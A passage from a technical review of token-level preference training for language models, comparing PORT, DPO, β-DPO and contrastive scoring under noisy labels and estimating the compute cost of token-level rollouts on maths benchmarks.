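The weights always lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT acts partly like a higher $\beta$. A fair comparison with DPO therefore requires tuning $\beta$ for both methods.

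Zhu and colleagues tested PORT on chat and safety data. With 30% of labels flipped, Llama-2-7B trained with PORT reached a win rate of 67.6% on the chat set AlpacaFarm, compared with 56.8% for DPO, 60.5% for conservative DPO, which softens all labels equally, and 64.8% for the best method that filters suspicious pairs. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and that filter were nearly tied, at 53.6% and 53.8%. The table shows the share of safe responses after training on a set of safety dialogues, and includes β-DPO, a whole-response method for noisy preferences.

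| Labels flipped | DPO | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 51% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 47% | 53% |

PORT's advantage over β-DPO grew with the amount of noise. Other methods came closer to PORT at the two higher noise levels. The filter reached 53% with 30% of labels flipped, and another whole-response method reached 48% with 40% flipped. None of these experiments involved mathematics, where checking answers rarely flips a pair and the main uncertainty is which tokens are wrong. PORT might even hinder the correction of mathematical mistakes. If a model habitually writes "112" instead of "102", the rejected token is more probable than the chosen one. PORT then gives that position less weight, because the rank difference cannot distinguish a doubtful label from a confident mistake.

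### The cost of a success curve

Token-level rollouts are expensive because each token needs a new set of endings. For a solution of $T$ tokens and $N$ rollouts per token, the number of generated tokens is about

$$N\big[(T-1)+(T-2)+\dots+1\big]\approx\frac{NT^2}{2}.$$

Doubling the length of a solution therefore quadruples the number of tokens generated to label it. Lin and colleagues needed an average of 581,425 extra tokens per wrong GSM8K solution and 7,613,942 per MATH solution, about 13 times as many. Under the formula, the MATH solutions would only have to be about 3.6 times as long as the GSM8K solutions to produce this difference. With 64 rollouts per token, labeling one 10,000-token solution from a reasoning model would require generating 3.2 billion tokens.

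Ko and colleagues reduced the work by stopping once 20 tokens in a row had no successful rollouts. They still used 4,047 hours on Nvidia A100 processors for 1,610 solutions, or about three weeks on eight processors.

| Test set | Solutions | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K | 700 | 392 | 0.6 |
| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 |

At the GSM1K rate, searching for cliffs in one solution to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems would take about 4,200 GPU-hours. Building the Cliff-DPO training pairs then requires up to 640 more rollouts per cliff to test the candidate tokens.

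Labelling steps instead of tokens avoids most of this computation. For a 135-token solution with ten equal steps, eight rollouts per step would generate roughly 5,000 tokens, about 1% of the number generated by 64 rollouts at every token. However, near a success probability of 0.6, using eight rollouts instead of 64 raises the standard error of the difference between two estimates from 0.087 to 0.245. Each label also covers a whole step instead of the token that caused the change.

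Contrastive scoring, the method behind cDPO, avoids rollouts by comparing two models trained on right and wrong solutions. Lin and colleagues count 78,393 passes through a model for training on GSM8K, plus two passes for each solution they score. For 7,500 solutions, this gives

$$\frac{78{,}393+2\times7{,}500}{581{,}425\times7{,}500}\approx0.00002,$$

or 0.002% of the rollout cost. The count treats a pass over a complete solution as equal to a pass that generates one token, so it understates the computation. It also leaves out the 64 solutions per problem that supply the training examples. At about 135 tokens each, those come to 65 million tokens, or 1.5% of the rollout total. Whole-response training needs a similar pool of samples to form its pairs, however, so little of that is an additional expense.

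Even with these corrections, contrastive scoring takes far less compute than running rollouts at every token. But its estimate is less direct, because it measures how differently two models predict a token, not whether the solution can still succeed after it.
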